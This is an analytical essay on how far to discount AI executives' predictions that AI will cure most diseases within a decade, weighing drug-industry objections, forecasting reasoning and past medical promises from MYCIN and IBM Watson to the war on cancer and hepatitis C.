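# How much to discount promises that AI will cure most diseases and compress decades of science

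## What is promised, and what it means to discount it

Since 2024 the heads of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies have predicted that their technology will cure most human diseases within about a decade. The best-known prediction comes from Dario Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before running Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has talked of ending disease on a similar timescale. Most drug company executives who have responded publicly think the dates are wrong.

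Everyone else has to decide how much to discount such promises, that is, how much less to expect than was promised. The discount matters outside medicine too, because the more people expect AI to cure, the easier it is to defend building risky AI quickly for the sake of those cures. Versions of the promise differ a good deal, so a discount that suits one may be wrong for another.

### The promise in Amodei's essay

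The fullest statement of the promise is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), which tries to sketch what the world might look like "if everything goes right". Every date in the essay depends on his definition of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology. It can do whatever a person working remotely can do with a computer, such as ordering materials or directing experiments. It can complete tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, asking questions when it needs to. It has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment through software. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

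The 5-to-10-year period starts only when such a system exists. Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but allowed that it could take much longer, then set the question aside and assumed it would come reasonably soon. He used the same definition again when he wrote about the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

He guessed that powerful AI would make major biological discoveries come at least ten times as fast. He then listed what that might produce, with reservations about most of the items.

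| Area | What Amodei expected | His own reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Eradication everywhere depends on poverty and inequality |
| Cancer | Elimination of most cancer; cuts of 95% or more in deaths and new cases "seem possible" | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases through embryo screening, and perhaps cures for most people who already have one | Conditions that affect a large share of the body's cells may hold out longest |
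| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune disease | Better treatment | He thought most of these easier than cancer, but did not promise to eliminate them |
| Mental illness | Probable cures for most of it | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure, such as psychopathy, may be harder |
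| Lifespan | A doubling, to about 150 years | Doctors would first need reliable measures of ageing |

Amodei called the contents of the essay guesses. He wrote that he had no rigorous method for making the list and that its details would almost certainly prove wrong, and he suggested that a group of specialists should write a better version. He also said that if everything on the list came true 7 to 12 years after he wrote it in October 2024, or between 2031 and 2036, that would fit an aggressive timeline for AI.

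### From the essay to the headline

In September 2026 Amodei posted on X that he thought it would be possible to cure most human disease in about 5 to 10 years, "as crazy as it may sound". Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, quotes the post. On 10 November, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, it released a video for investors. In it Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and that he thought this would take less than a decade.

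That sentence promises more than the 2024 claims in the table. In 2024 Amodei expected better treatment for heart disease, and by 2026 he counted it among the diseases that will vanish. "Most cancer" had become cancer, and "most mental illness" had become mental illness. The 2024 essay suggested that Alzheimer's could be prevented but warned that patients who already have it might not recover, which falls well short of making the disease a relic, at least for the first generation. The essay did have some sweeping language of its own, such as Amodei's hope that today's children would grow up to hear of disease as people now hear of scurvy or smallpox.

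The sentence also omitted the most important condition, that powerful AI has to exist first. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 means before November 2036. If the cures take 5 years from the arrival of powerful AI, it has to arrive by late 2031. If they take 10, it has to be here already. The investor video therefore presented the essay's aggressive scenario without labeling it as aggressive. Amodei had been more careful in July. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that he told STAT, a medical news site, that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year. He attributed this partly to the limits of current systems and partly to researchers' ability to use them and the infrastructure around research.

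Journalists dropped further qualifications. In the same video Amodei said that "if we do this right" an age of miracles was possible, but the headline of Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* leaves out the "if". The article's closing note does say that the forecast is a personal estimate with no medical study or clinical trial behind it. It adds that in the prospectus, the legal document for people buying the shares, Anthropic wrote more cautiously that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach. On 19 November, the day the shares began trading, Amodei again spoke conditionally, saying that a powerful enough AI working with people "could" compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade, according to newmoney's *Novartis*, a Greek account of a Financial Times report. He had made both the strong claim and the hedged one within nine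 days, and a discount that fits the strong claim is too harsh for the hedged one.

Hassabis's claim about drug development also lost its qualifiers when it was repeated. In April 2025, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, he said that AI could help to cure all disease, perhaps within the next decade, and that he saw no reason why not. Techzim quotes him as saying that the usual ten years of drug development could "maybe" come down to "months, or even weeks". By November 2026 NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, was reporting that he had suggested AI could compress a decade of drug discovery into weeks, with no mention of the "maybe" or the months. According to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*, he stopped running DeepMind in August 2026 and became its chairman, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet, its parent company. He still heads Isomorphic Labs, the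 drug discovery company he founded.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, sometimes appears in the same lists. Xataka's *Los consejeros delegados de las farmacéuticas no se creen que la IA* quotes him only as saying that he wants the cures for cancer and Alzheimer's, and so does not want to stop technological progress. This is a wish with no date or forecast, so there is nothing to discount.

### How a drug reaches patients

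To understand the drug makers' answer, it helps to know how a new medicine is developed. Researchers start with a target, usually a protein whose behaviour contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the target does, then test it in cells and animals for effect and toxicity. Hindustan Times' *An AI revolution in drugmaking is under way* says this stage before human trials usually takes three to five years. In human trials, Phase 1 establishes safety and dose, Phase 2 looks for first signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 seeks confirmation in large groups. A regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether the company may sell the drug. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis, says the whole process takes 12 years on average, 4 of them before the first human dose, which leaves about 8 for trials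 and review. Others in the industry put the total at 10 to 12 years, or 15. The success rate is the share of drugs in a trial phase that go on to the next phase, or to approval. Narasimhan puts it at 8% from the first human trial to approval.

These figures already give reason to doubt the promise. If AI eliminated the first stage and left the others unchanged, a drug conceived in November 2026 would reach pharmacies in about 2034, provided it was one of the 8% that succeed. On that schedule, most of the drugs needed to end cancer by 2036 would have to enter human trials by about 2028.

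### The drug makers' reply

Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, gave the bluntest answer in the Wall Street Journal report: "That's complete BS." He was recalling a conversation with a technology executive he did not name, who had told him that AI would cure 90% of human disease in the next seven years. Others soon dropped that context and applied the phrase to Amodei. Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, for instance, presented it as Leiden's verdict on the timelines in the investor video. Leiden may well think the same of those timelines, but the claim he was mocking was bolder than the essay's, with a shorter deadline and no condition about powerful AI.

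Leiden also reported that Vertex had used roughly 50 AI companies to search its data on 10,000 drug compounds, and none of them had generated a working drug. This deserves some weight as evidence about the tools now on sale, since fifty attempts is a lot and Vertex would have profited from a success. The test bears much less on what Amodei wrote in 2024, because none of those companies sold powerful AI by his definition. The result is also hard to interpret without knowing how many working drugs Vertex's own chemists would have found in the same compounds. About nine in ten drugs fail even after they reach human trials, so a score of zero is less damning than it sounds. Leiden's own conclusion was narrower than the headlines. He finds AI useful as a scientist's copilot but says it does not work "by itself".

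Other executives raised specific doubts. Dave Ricks, head of Eli Lilly, said on a podcast early in 2026 that AI was far from curing cancer, as Fortune (2026) reported. After the November video he called Amodei's prospect amazing but unlikely, and named proof in randomised human trials as the slowest part of the work. George Yancopoulos, chief scientific officer of Regeneron, said that AI would not miraculously cut 15 years to 5, according to newmoney's *Θα θεραπεύσει η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη τον καρκίνο σε 10 χρόνια;*, a Greek account of the Journal's report. Alex Devereson, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, pointed to safety. About a quarter of failures in the middle and late stages of development come from drugs having unintended effects elsewhere in the body, which present AI models struggle to predict. He added that investors were funding the easiest problems rather than the most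 important ones.

Narasimhan said AI could save up to two of the four years before human trials. Over the next decade, it might shorten the whole development process from 12 years to 8, and he hoped it would raise the success rate from 8% to 12%. For every 100 drugs that enter trials, that would mean 12 approvals instead of 8, each arriving four years sooner. This would be a large improvement by the industry's standards, but far less than a century of progress in a decade. He rejected the idea of a cure for cancer within 5 to 10 years because, he said, scientists understand perhaps 5% of what goes on in the human body, but far more of language and programming, where AI learns well. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the AI companies' forecasts and his own industry's caution, and he described the disagreement as one about how long the gap in knowledge will take to close.

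### What each side stands to gain

Amodei made the strong version of his claim in a sales document. Anthropic planned to raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion by selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. Rami Elghandour, a biotechnology executive whom Kalinic quotes, called the claims insane things to say in such a pitch. Anthropic also has a commercial stake in medicine. It has bought several small biotechnology companies, begun its own drug discovery, and wants drug makers as customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* describes an interview in which Amodei said that a model with better biochemistry would mean little to most consumers but might be worth ten times more to a company like Pfizer. Hassabis is in a similar position with Isomorphic Labs, whose stated mission is to "solve all diseases with AI", as Swissinfo's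 *From London to Lausanne* reports. In November 2026, Isomorphic announced that it had raised $5 billion.

Money is probably not Amodei's only motive. His father died in 2006 of a disease, and a few years later researchers found a cure that raised the recovery rate from 50% to 95%. That is a good reason to think he is sincere, but not that he is accurate, since people who badly want something tend to overrate its chances. In the essay, he explained that he had avoided talking much about AI's benefits because company leaders who do so can come off like propagandists. In August 2026 he wrote on X that the line about AI curing cancer was a cliché that most people think is deceptive.

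The drug makers have conflicting interests too. Their companies' value depends on knowing how to take a molecule through trials, so it would be bad for them if a software company could do it in a few years. But they also buy AI. Eli Lilly and the chip maker Nvidia plan to spend up to $1 billion over five years on studying AI's uses in areas such as drug discovery and robotics. AstraZeneca, whose chief executive Pascal Soriot called talk of curing cancer "maybe a little bit of a jump", has paid $40 million up front to Insitro, an AI biotechnology company. A buyer has some reason to talk the product down, but also reason to look hard at whether it works, and people who have watched nine in ten drugs fail know things about failure that AI researchers may not. Narasimhan's interests are the hardest to judge, because he also sits on Anthropic's board. When he contradicts Anthropic's chief executive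 in the week of the share sale, he speaks against his interest in Anthropic and in line with his interest in the drug industry.

### Three kinds of discount

"I don't believe it" can mean three things. The first is that the thing may never happen, which calls for a discount in probability. If a friend who offers to help with house moves turns up half the time, the help you can expect is half of what was offered. The second is that it will happen late, which calls for a discount in delay, as when a builder promises a kitchen in six weeks and finishes in twelve. The third is that it will happen but amount to less than promised, which calls for a discount in size, as when a car sold on 60 miles to the gallon gets 45.

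People in this dispute often apply different kinds of discount. Narasimhan's objection is mostly about delay and partly about size, since 8% to 12% is a modest gain. Leiden's "BS" is about probability. Amodei's reservations in the essay cover all three: powerful AI might take much longer than he assumed (delay), rare cancers might persist (size), and everything had to go right (probability).

The kinds of discount also interact, so a percentage alone means little. To use invented figures, someone could consistently give a 95% cut in cancer deaths a 3% chance by 2036 and a 40% chance by 2070, and give a one-third cut by 2036 a chance somewhere in between. The discount depends on which version of the promise it applies to, which is why the slide from "most" to "all" and from "could" to "will" matters so much.

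Conditions work the same way. For the cures to arrive by a given date, powerful AI has to arrive early enough, and the cures have to follow from it in the time that remains. The chance of both is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. A reader who puts each of those at 50% should give the whole promise a 25% chance. The essay addresses only the second, and leaving the condition out of a headline may lead people to assume the first is settled.

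### Base rates and evidence

To put a number on any of this, forecasters usually start with the base rate, which is how often claims of a given kind have come true. Similarly, if a bus has been late on 6 of the last 20 mornings, the base rate of lateness is 30%. The reference class is the set of cases counted, which here could be all 20 mornings or only the 5 on which it snowed. Choosing a different reference class can greatly change the base rate, and there is no formula for deciding which one to use.

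New evidence then moves the estimate by an amount that depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A smoke alarm that goes off in 95 of 100 fires, and on 1 of 100 nights without a fire, has a ratio of 95, so it is worth getting up when it sounds. If the alarm also went off whenever somebody made toast, the ratio would be not far above 1.

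The arithmetic multiplies the starting odds, meaning the chance that something is true against the chance that it is not, by the likelihood ratio. Suppose that 10% of comparable promises have come true, which gives odds of 1 to 9. Evidence with a ratio of 3 makes them 3 to 9, or 25%. Now suppose the evidence is only that an AI executive predicts cures in a video for investors. If he would do so 95 times in 100 when the prediction was sound, and 80 times in 100 when it was not, the ratio is about 1.2, and the 10% rises to a little under 12%. (Again, the inputs are invented.) Even if he is honest, his statement hardly counts, because he would probably have made it anyway. Much the same holds for a drug company executive who says that drug development is hard. Statements against the speaker's interest, such as Narasimhan's doubts about the company on whose board he sits, or Amodei's admission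 in July that the tenfold speed-up had not yet begun, carry more weight.

The remaining choice is the reference class, on which sceptics and optimists disagree. A sceptic can count past promises to conquer a major disease by a certain date, or past drugs that entered trials, 8% of which succeeded. An optimist will object that the past is a poor guide because none of those cases involved anything like millions of tireless researchers working at many times human speed. That objection has some force for the discovery of new ideas and molecules, but less for what happens afterwards, because whatever powerful AI invents will still have to be proven in patients, like every earlier candidate.

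## How earlier promises of medical breakthroughs turned out

Doctors, officials and computer scientists have promised large medical advances by particular dates for more than fifty years. Anyone can check such a promise against what existed when the date came, but later events matter too, because some promises that looked broken at the deadline were fulfilled late. The earlier promises most similar to Amodei's claims are about AI in medicine, and they go back further than most people assume.

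### Programs that advise doctors

In 1970 William Schwartz, a physician at Tufts University, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that computers would support doctors' thinking and in some cases largely replace it. He expected medicine to look very different by 2000. Within a few years, researchers at Stanford University had a program that seemed to prove him right. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe began as a doctoral project in the early 1970s, advised doctors on severe bacterial infections. It asked the doctor questions about the patient, applied several hundred if-then rules that specialists had helped write, then identified the most likely bacteria and recommended a course of antibiotics.

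MYCIN, a computer program for choosing antibiotics, did well when Victor Yu and colleagues tested it for a 1979 paper in *JAMA*. They collected treatments for ten meningitis cases from MYCIN and nine human prescribers, five of them specialists on the medical faculty. Eight outside experts then judged the treatments without knowing which came from the computer. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's treatments and between 42.5% and 62.5% of each specialist's. MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two of 80 verdicts, but matching specialists was a remarkable result for 1979.

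No hospital put MYCIN into routine use. It ran on a large shared computer when few wards had terminals, and it could not read a patient's records, so a doctor had to type in everything it needed, which could take half an hour. Nobody had settled who would be responsible if its advice harmed someone. PUFF, which Stanford researchers built from MYCIN's underlying software, did go into regular use, interpreting breathing tests at a San Francisco hospital. Its job was narrower, and the measurements already came from a machine. In 2000, hospitals used computers mostly for records, bills and laboratory results.

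IBM made a far more expensive attempt. Its Watson program beat two human champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and in March 2012 IBM announced that it would work with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, to turn Watson into an adviser on cancer treatment. IBM planned to test it with a few oncologists in late 2012 and distribute it more widely in late 2013. Watson for Oncology went on sale somewhat late, and by 2017 reporters at STAT could find only a few dozen hospitals that had adopted it. Doctors at Manipal Hospitals in India reported that it agreed with their panel of specialists on 93% of 638 breast cancer cases, but nobody checked whether patients lived longer.

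In 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson. In one case, Watson suggested giving a drug that can cause serious bleeding to a lung cancer patient who was already bleeding severely. The patient was invented, so no one was harmed. But Sloan Kettering's doctors had also trained Watson largely on a small number of invented cases, so its advice reflected their preferences more than any record of which treatments had worked.

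MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston ran a separate Watson project, which many accounts confuse with the Sloan Kettering product. The project began in 2012 and was first used for leukaemia, according to Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. The system, called the Oncology Expert Advisor, was meant to apply Watson to the records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients to help doctors advise on care and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). By late 2016 the hospital had shelved it. University of Texas auditors put the cost at more than $62.1 million, as Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* reported, and found that the hospital had skirted the university's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned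 $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017).

The auditors examined contracts, so their findings are weak evidence about the quality of Watson's advice. A more telling problem, reported in Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*, was that nobody had updated the system to work with the hospital's new patient-record software, so it could not use current patients' data. Forty years after MYCIN, connecting a program to patients' records was still an obstacle. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health, the division it had built around such products, to an investment firm, Francisco Partners.

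### The end of radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the best-known AI forecast in medicine at a Toronto conference in 2016. He said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, reports that he then said it might take ten, but several later accounts include only the five-year figure. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers no objection from Richard Sutton or Yoshua Bengio, two other leading AI researchers on stage.

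About ten years have passed since Hinton's prediction. The Mayo Clinic, one of the largest American hospital groups, has 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Nationally, the Neiman Health Policy Institute, a research body linked to the American College of Radiology, counted about 37,500 radiologists in 2023 who were enrolled to treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. It expects that number to grow by about 26% over three decades even if hospitals add no training places. The government's Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5% growth in radiology jobs from 2024 to 2034, against 3% for all occupations, as CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports. Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez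 (2026) in Fortune, which suggests that hospitals still want to employ them.

Gans separates what Hinton predicted from what he recommended, and the prediction has held up better. Hinton predicted that AI would read scans better than people do. Knowable Magazine judged in 2026 that he had been largely right, since radiologists now work alongside software that matches or exceeds their performance. Roughly three-quarters of the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 2025 were for radiology. But finding one kind of abnormality is only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes advising other doctors, deciding which scan a patient needs and carrying out some procedures.

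Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was bad. Had hospitals followed it, they would have closed training places just as they came to need more radiologists, who take years to train. Specialists who spoke to CNN attributed the rising demand to an ageing population and doctors' growing use of scans. The Decoder reports that Hinton now says he was right about the direction, but that AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate rather than replacing them.

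### The war on cancer

American campaigners set the first famous deadline for curing cancer in 1970. To build support for a large research programme, they compared a cure to the Moon landing, and Congress passed resolutions calling for a cure by 1976, the country's two-hundredth birthday. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, and research funding increased. No cure had been found by 1976, and about half of the Americans diagnosed with cancer in the mid-1970s survived for at least five years.

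Each later target for reducing cancer deaths had a later deadline. In the 1980s the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency that runs the programme, aimed to halve cancer deaths by 2000. According to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003), it stopped mentioning the goal well before then, after critics accused it of promising too much. In 1996 the American Cancer Society, a charity, challenged the country to halve the cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015. The rate fell by 26%, by the society's later count.

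In February 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, the NCI's director, announced a bolder goal, to "eliminate the suffering and death" from cancer by 2015. His reasons were similar to those people now give for AI. He said the growth in understanding of cancer almost mimicked Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *2015* (Miller, 2003), an interview the institute published that May, he compared knowledge to a penny that doubles every day. The penny is worth 64 cents after a week and more than $5 million after thirty days, and he thought cancer research was past its second week. His evidence was the number of published cancer papers, which had grown from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million.

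That is more than a tenfold increase in papers. Over the same three decades the cancer death rate, adjusted for the population's changing ages, fell by only a few percent, after rising for most of the period. The doubling penny illustrated how much scientists had published, and von Eschenbach gave no evidence that deaths followed the same curve. He did point to a bottleneck, with about 100 cancer drugs in Phase 3 trials at the end of 2002 but only a handful approved by the FDA each year.

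His examples of new technology included AI software that had found a pattern of blood proteins that seemed to reveal early ovarian cancer. Keith Baggerly and other statisticians at MD Anderson later reanalysed the data and concluded that the pattern probably came from how laboratories had processed the samples. The test never reached routine use.

By May, von Eschenbach had narrowed his goal, saying that it did not mean curing cancer. He said doctors would eliminate some cancers and control the rest, so that patients lived with them as people live with diabetes. He thought complete elimination was unlikely in the foreseeable future. Robert Cook-Deegan, a historian of science, doubted that the distinction helped. He told The Cancer Letter that ending all suffering from cancer would seem to require either preventing every case or having fully effective treatments for every type. He predicted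 "regret in 2016" and warned that broken promises would reduce the institute's political influence.

In 2005 a senator asked what it would take to reach the goal five years early. Von Eschenbach answered in *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach* that it would take $4.2 billion over five years, on top of an annual budget of nearly $5 billion. He acknowledged that this might not fully achieve the goal by 2010, but calculated that raising the survival rate from 65% to 90% by then could save 850,000 more lives.

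About 596,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015, more than the 570,000 or so that von Eschenbach had expected for 2005. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026) projects 626,140 deaths for this year. The totals are rising because the population is growing and ageing, and cancer is mostly a disease of older people. The age-adjusted death rate, a fairer measure of the researchers' progress, fell by 34% between its peak in 1991 and 2023, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026). *Cancer statistics, 2026* estimates that 4.8 million more people would have died had the rate stayed at its peak. Five-year survival has reached 70%, about five points higher than when von Eschenbach wrote of 90%.

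Some gains are much larger. Since the mid-1990s, five-year survival has risen from 32% to 62% for myeloma, a blood cancer, and from 16% to 35% for melanoma that has spread to distant organs. Survival figures can overstate progress, because finding a cancer earlier lengthens the time between diagnosis and death even when treatment changes nothing. Death rates avoid this problem, but they also reflect things other than medicine. Siegel and colleagues report that smoking causes more than 80% of American lung cancers, and that the share of people who smoke fell from 42% in 1964 to 11% in 2023. They list the decline in smoking first among the causes of the falling death rate, ahead of earlier detection and better treatment.

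The 34% fall in the cancer death rate over 32 years is about 1.3% a year. At that pace, the rate would fall by about 48% in fifty years and 73% in a hundred, and the cut of 95% or more that Amodei thought possible would take about 230 years. So even if AI packed a century into a decade, that century would have to bring more progress than the trend since 1991 implies. It may, since progress need not be steady and new treatments such as immunotherapy are fairly recent. But a good part of the decline since 1991 came from people giving up cigarettes, which laboratory research would not have sped up.

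### The genome and the medicine it was to bring

Cook-Deegan thought some grand scientific goals were sensible, and he cited the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, as one success. It began in 1990 with a fifteen-year plan and finished in April 2003, two years early. Whether the sequence helped patients as forecast is a separate question.

Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project, made several dated predictions about its medical benefits. At the White House announcement of a draft of the sequence in June 2000, he expected genetic diagnosis of diseases within about ten years, new treatments perhaps five years after that, and a complete transformation of medicine in fifteen or twenty. President Clinton went further and imagined that his generation's grandchildren might know cancer only as a constellation. In a 2001 *JAMA* article, Collins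 and the geneticist Victor McKusick expected that by 2010 tests would predict a person's risk for as many as a dozen common conditions. By 2020 they expected drugs designed from genetic knowledge for diabetes, high blood pressure, mental illness and many other conditions, and treatment of each cancer according to its genetic makeup.

In 2010 companies did sell tests of genetic risk, but the tests predicted little. Nina Paynter and colleagues in Boston checked about a hundred genetic variants that earlier studies had linked to heart disease against the records of 19,000 women followed for about twelve years. Once they allowed for the usual risk factors, the variants did not improve predictions of who would fall ill. Family history was a better predictor. Collins conceded in *Nature* that year that the project had not yet directly affected the health care of most people. He suggested that people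 overestimate the effects of new technology in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

By 2020 he had a better case, mainly in cancer and rare diseases. Researchers searching tumour DNA found in 2002 that many melanomas carry a fault in a gene called BRAF, and a drug aimed at it reached patients in 2011. Doctors routinely tested several kinds of tumour for such faults to choose a treatment. French researchers traced very high cholesterol in certain families to a gene called PCSK9 in 2003, and drugs that block its protein went on sale in 2015. But patients with high blood pressure or mental illness were still taking drugs that owed almost nothing to genome research. That remains broadly true in 2026, and most people have never had a doctor use their DNA to predict a common disease.

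Treatments for single-gene diseases can take decades to arrive even when scientists know exactly what is wrong. Collins helped find the gene for cystic fibrosis in 1989, but the first drug to treat most patients with the disease, Trikafta, came thirty years later, in 2019. Scientists linked sickle cell disease to abnormal haemoglobin in 1949, and the first gene-editing treatment for it won approval in the United States in December 2023. It requires chemotherapy and had a list price of $2.2 million, so few patients have received it.

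The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000, but the medical advances expected to follow came slowly and unevenly because sequencing was not the only constraint. Most common diseases turned out to involve hundreds of genes, each with a small effect. Even when a disease had a clear genetic cause, researchers still had to develop a drug that was safe to give to people.

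### A promise that came true

Hepatitis C is a virus that slowly destroys the liver. Researchers at Chiron, a Californian company, identified it in 1989. The first treatment, injections of a protein called interferon, cured fewer than one patient in five. By the early 2000s a combination of drugs cured about half, but for most patients the treatment took nearly a year and had miserable side effects.

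Drug designers had trouble testing treatments for hepatitis C because the virus would not grow in laboratory cells. In 1999 Volker Lohmann, Ralf Bartenschlager and colleagues in Germany got part of its genetic material to copy itself in human liver cells, which let companies screen thousands of compounds against it. In November 2011 Gilead, an American drug company, agreed to pay about $11 billion for Pharmasset, a small firm whose pill had cured nearly everyone in early trials in some groups of patients. The companies said American approval could come in 2014, and the FDA approved the pill, sofosbuvir, in December 2013. Within a year a once-daily combination was curing more than 90% of patients in eight to twelve weeks.

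The forecast came true slightly early, and the drug cures a disease that kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. Several things made this forecast easier to meet than von Eschenbach's for cancer. The virus has its own enzymes, which a drug can block without much harm to the patient, and it has no dormant form that hides from treatment, as HIV does. Trials were quick because a blood test twelve weeks after the last pill shows whether the patient is cured. Gilead also made its forecast only two years ahead, when the drug was already starting Phase 3, whereas von Eschenbach was forecasting twelve years ahead for drugs that mostly did not exist. The cure came 24 years after the virus was discovered.

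The cure for hepatitis C has been slow to reach patients. A course of sofosbuvir initially cost $84,000 in the United States. In 2016 the World Health Organization set a target of cutting new infections by 90% and deaths by 65% by 2030. In 2022 about 50 million people were still infected, and only about a fifth of those who needed treatment had received it, although generic versions had become cheap in many countries.

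### What became of 101 promising papers

Famous cases are a poor sample because people retell the spectacular failures, and anyone can pick a success to balance them. It is better to choose the list of promises first and then find out what became of every one. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) did this for laboratory research.

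The researchers searched articles published from 1979 to 1983 in six leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*. Of 25,190 articles, 562 contained words such as "therapy", "vaccine" or "clinical". They then kept those whose abstracts clearly claimed that the finding could lead to a new treatment or means of prevention. They left out reviews, work on diagnosis, studies that only examined how a disease works, and technologies that doctors had already used in people for the same purpose. That left 101 papers, and the researchers checked what had come of each by October 2002, about twenty years later.

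| Stage reached by October 2002 | Papers | Share of the 101 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% |
| Licensed for use in patients | 5 | 5% |
| In wide use for the licensed purpose | 1 | 1% |

Of the 101 promises, 74 never reached a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get the treatment so that the groups are comparable. Of the 27 that did, 19 had at least one good result, but only 5 of those 19 were licensed. The one great success was the ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs that millions of people take. Technologies that had not led to a published human study within ten to twelve years were unlikely ever to do so.

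Papers with an author from industry moved into human testing about eight times as fast as the others, though the uncertainty is wide (three to nineteen times). *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, a later review by Ioannidis, gives tenfold for industry authors and threefold for industry funding. In a 2004 commentary, *Materializing research promises*, Ioannidis took the faster progress of industry papers to mean that companies mostly develop what they have worked on from the start and leave independent discoveries alone. Companies may also have been good at choosing projects that would work. More money and effort would have advanced many of the other discoveries if the main problem was neglect, but few if companies had already chosen the most promising ones.

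Lovell-Badge (2013), in *How to distort 0.004% of the statistics*, pointed out that two of the technologies succeeded after the researchers stopped counting. Rotavirus vaccines that built on one of the papers had since been licensed, and eflornithine had become an important treatment for sleeping sickness. He put the totals at 7 licensed and 2 in wide use. The search also missed influential work on growth hormone and on cytokines, the signalling proteins of the immune system, because those papers did not contain the search terms. Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist, had reason to look for successes, since he was writing for a group that defends animal research, against campaigners who had misused the study. Even with his corrections, about 93% of the promises had not led to a licensed product.

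His other objection is harder to settle. Basic research often helps medicine by answering general questions, as the discovery of DNA's structure did, and a search for explicit promises cannot count that. The study is therefore weak evidence about the value of basic research as a whole. It is good evidence about what happens when scientists say a particular finding will lead to a treatment, and those are the claims that need discounting. The sample was also favourable to such claims, since it came from the most selective journals of the time.

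Ioannidis partly blamed the slow path from laboratory to clinic, but he also suspected that the biology of the 1980s and 1990s had been too simple, with researchers tracing one or a few pathways in diseases that involve dozens or hundreds of genes. Given stubborn chronic illnesses and new infections, he thought it premature to believe a then-recent claim that all human disease would be gone by 2050. In a 2008 paper in *Science*, discussed on the blog Science-Based Medicine, he and colleagues traced treatments that had become prominent back to their first scientific descriptions. The median gap was 24 years, the same as for hepatitis C.

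### Which promises failed, came late or came smaller

Sorting the cases by the kind of discount they would have needed gives a mixed picture.

| Promise | On the date | Since then | Discount it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers transform doctors' work by 2000 (1970) | MYCIN had matched specialists in a test; no hospital used it | Image-reading software in wide use | Delay and size |
| Watson advises oncologists widely by late 2013 (2012) | Not yet on general sale | A few dozen hospitals, then a sale of the business | Probability |
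| AI reads scans better than radiologists by 2021, or 2026 (2016) | Some tools as good or better by 2026 | Too early to say | Small |
| No need to train radiologists (2016) | More radiologists than in 2016 | Further growth forecast | Probability |
| Cancer cure by 1976 (1970) | About half of patients survived five years | 70% do | Delay and size |
| Cancer death rate halved by 2015 (1996) | Down 26% | Down 34% from its peak by 2023 | Size |
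| No suffering or death from cancer by 2015 (2003) | About 596,000 deaths a year | About 626,000 | Probability |
| Gene-based drugs for common diseases by 2020 (2001) | Good ones for some cancers, high cholesterol and rare diseases | Slow additions | Delay and size |
| Hepatitis C pill approved in 2014 (2011) | Approved in December 2013 | Cures more than 90% of those treated | None |

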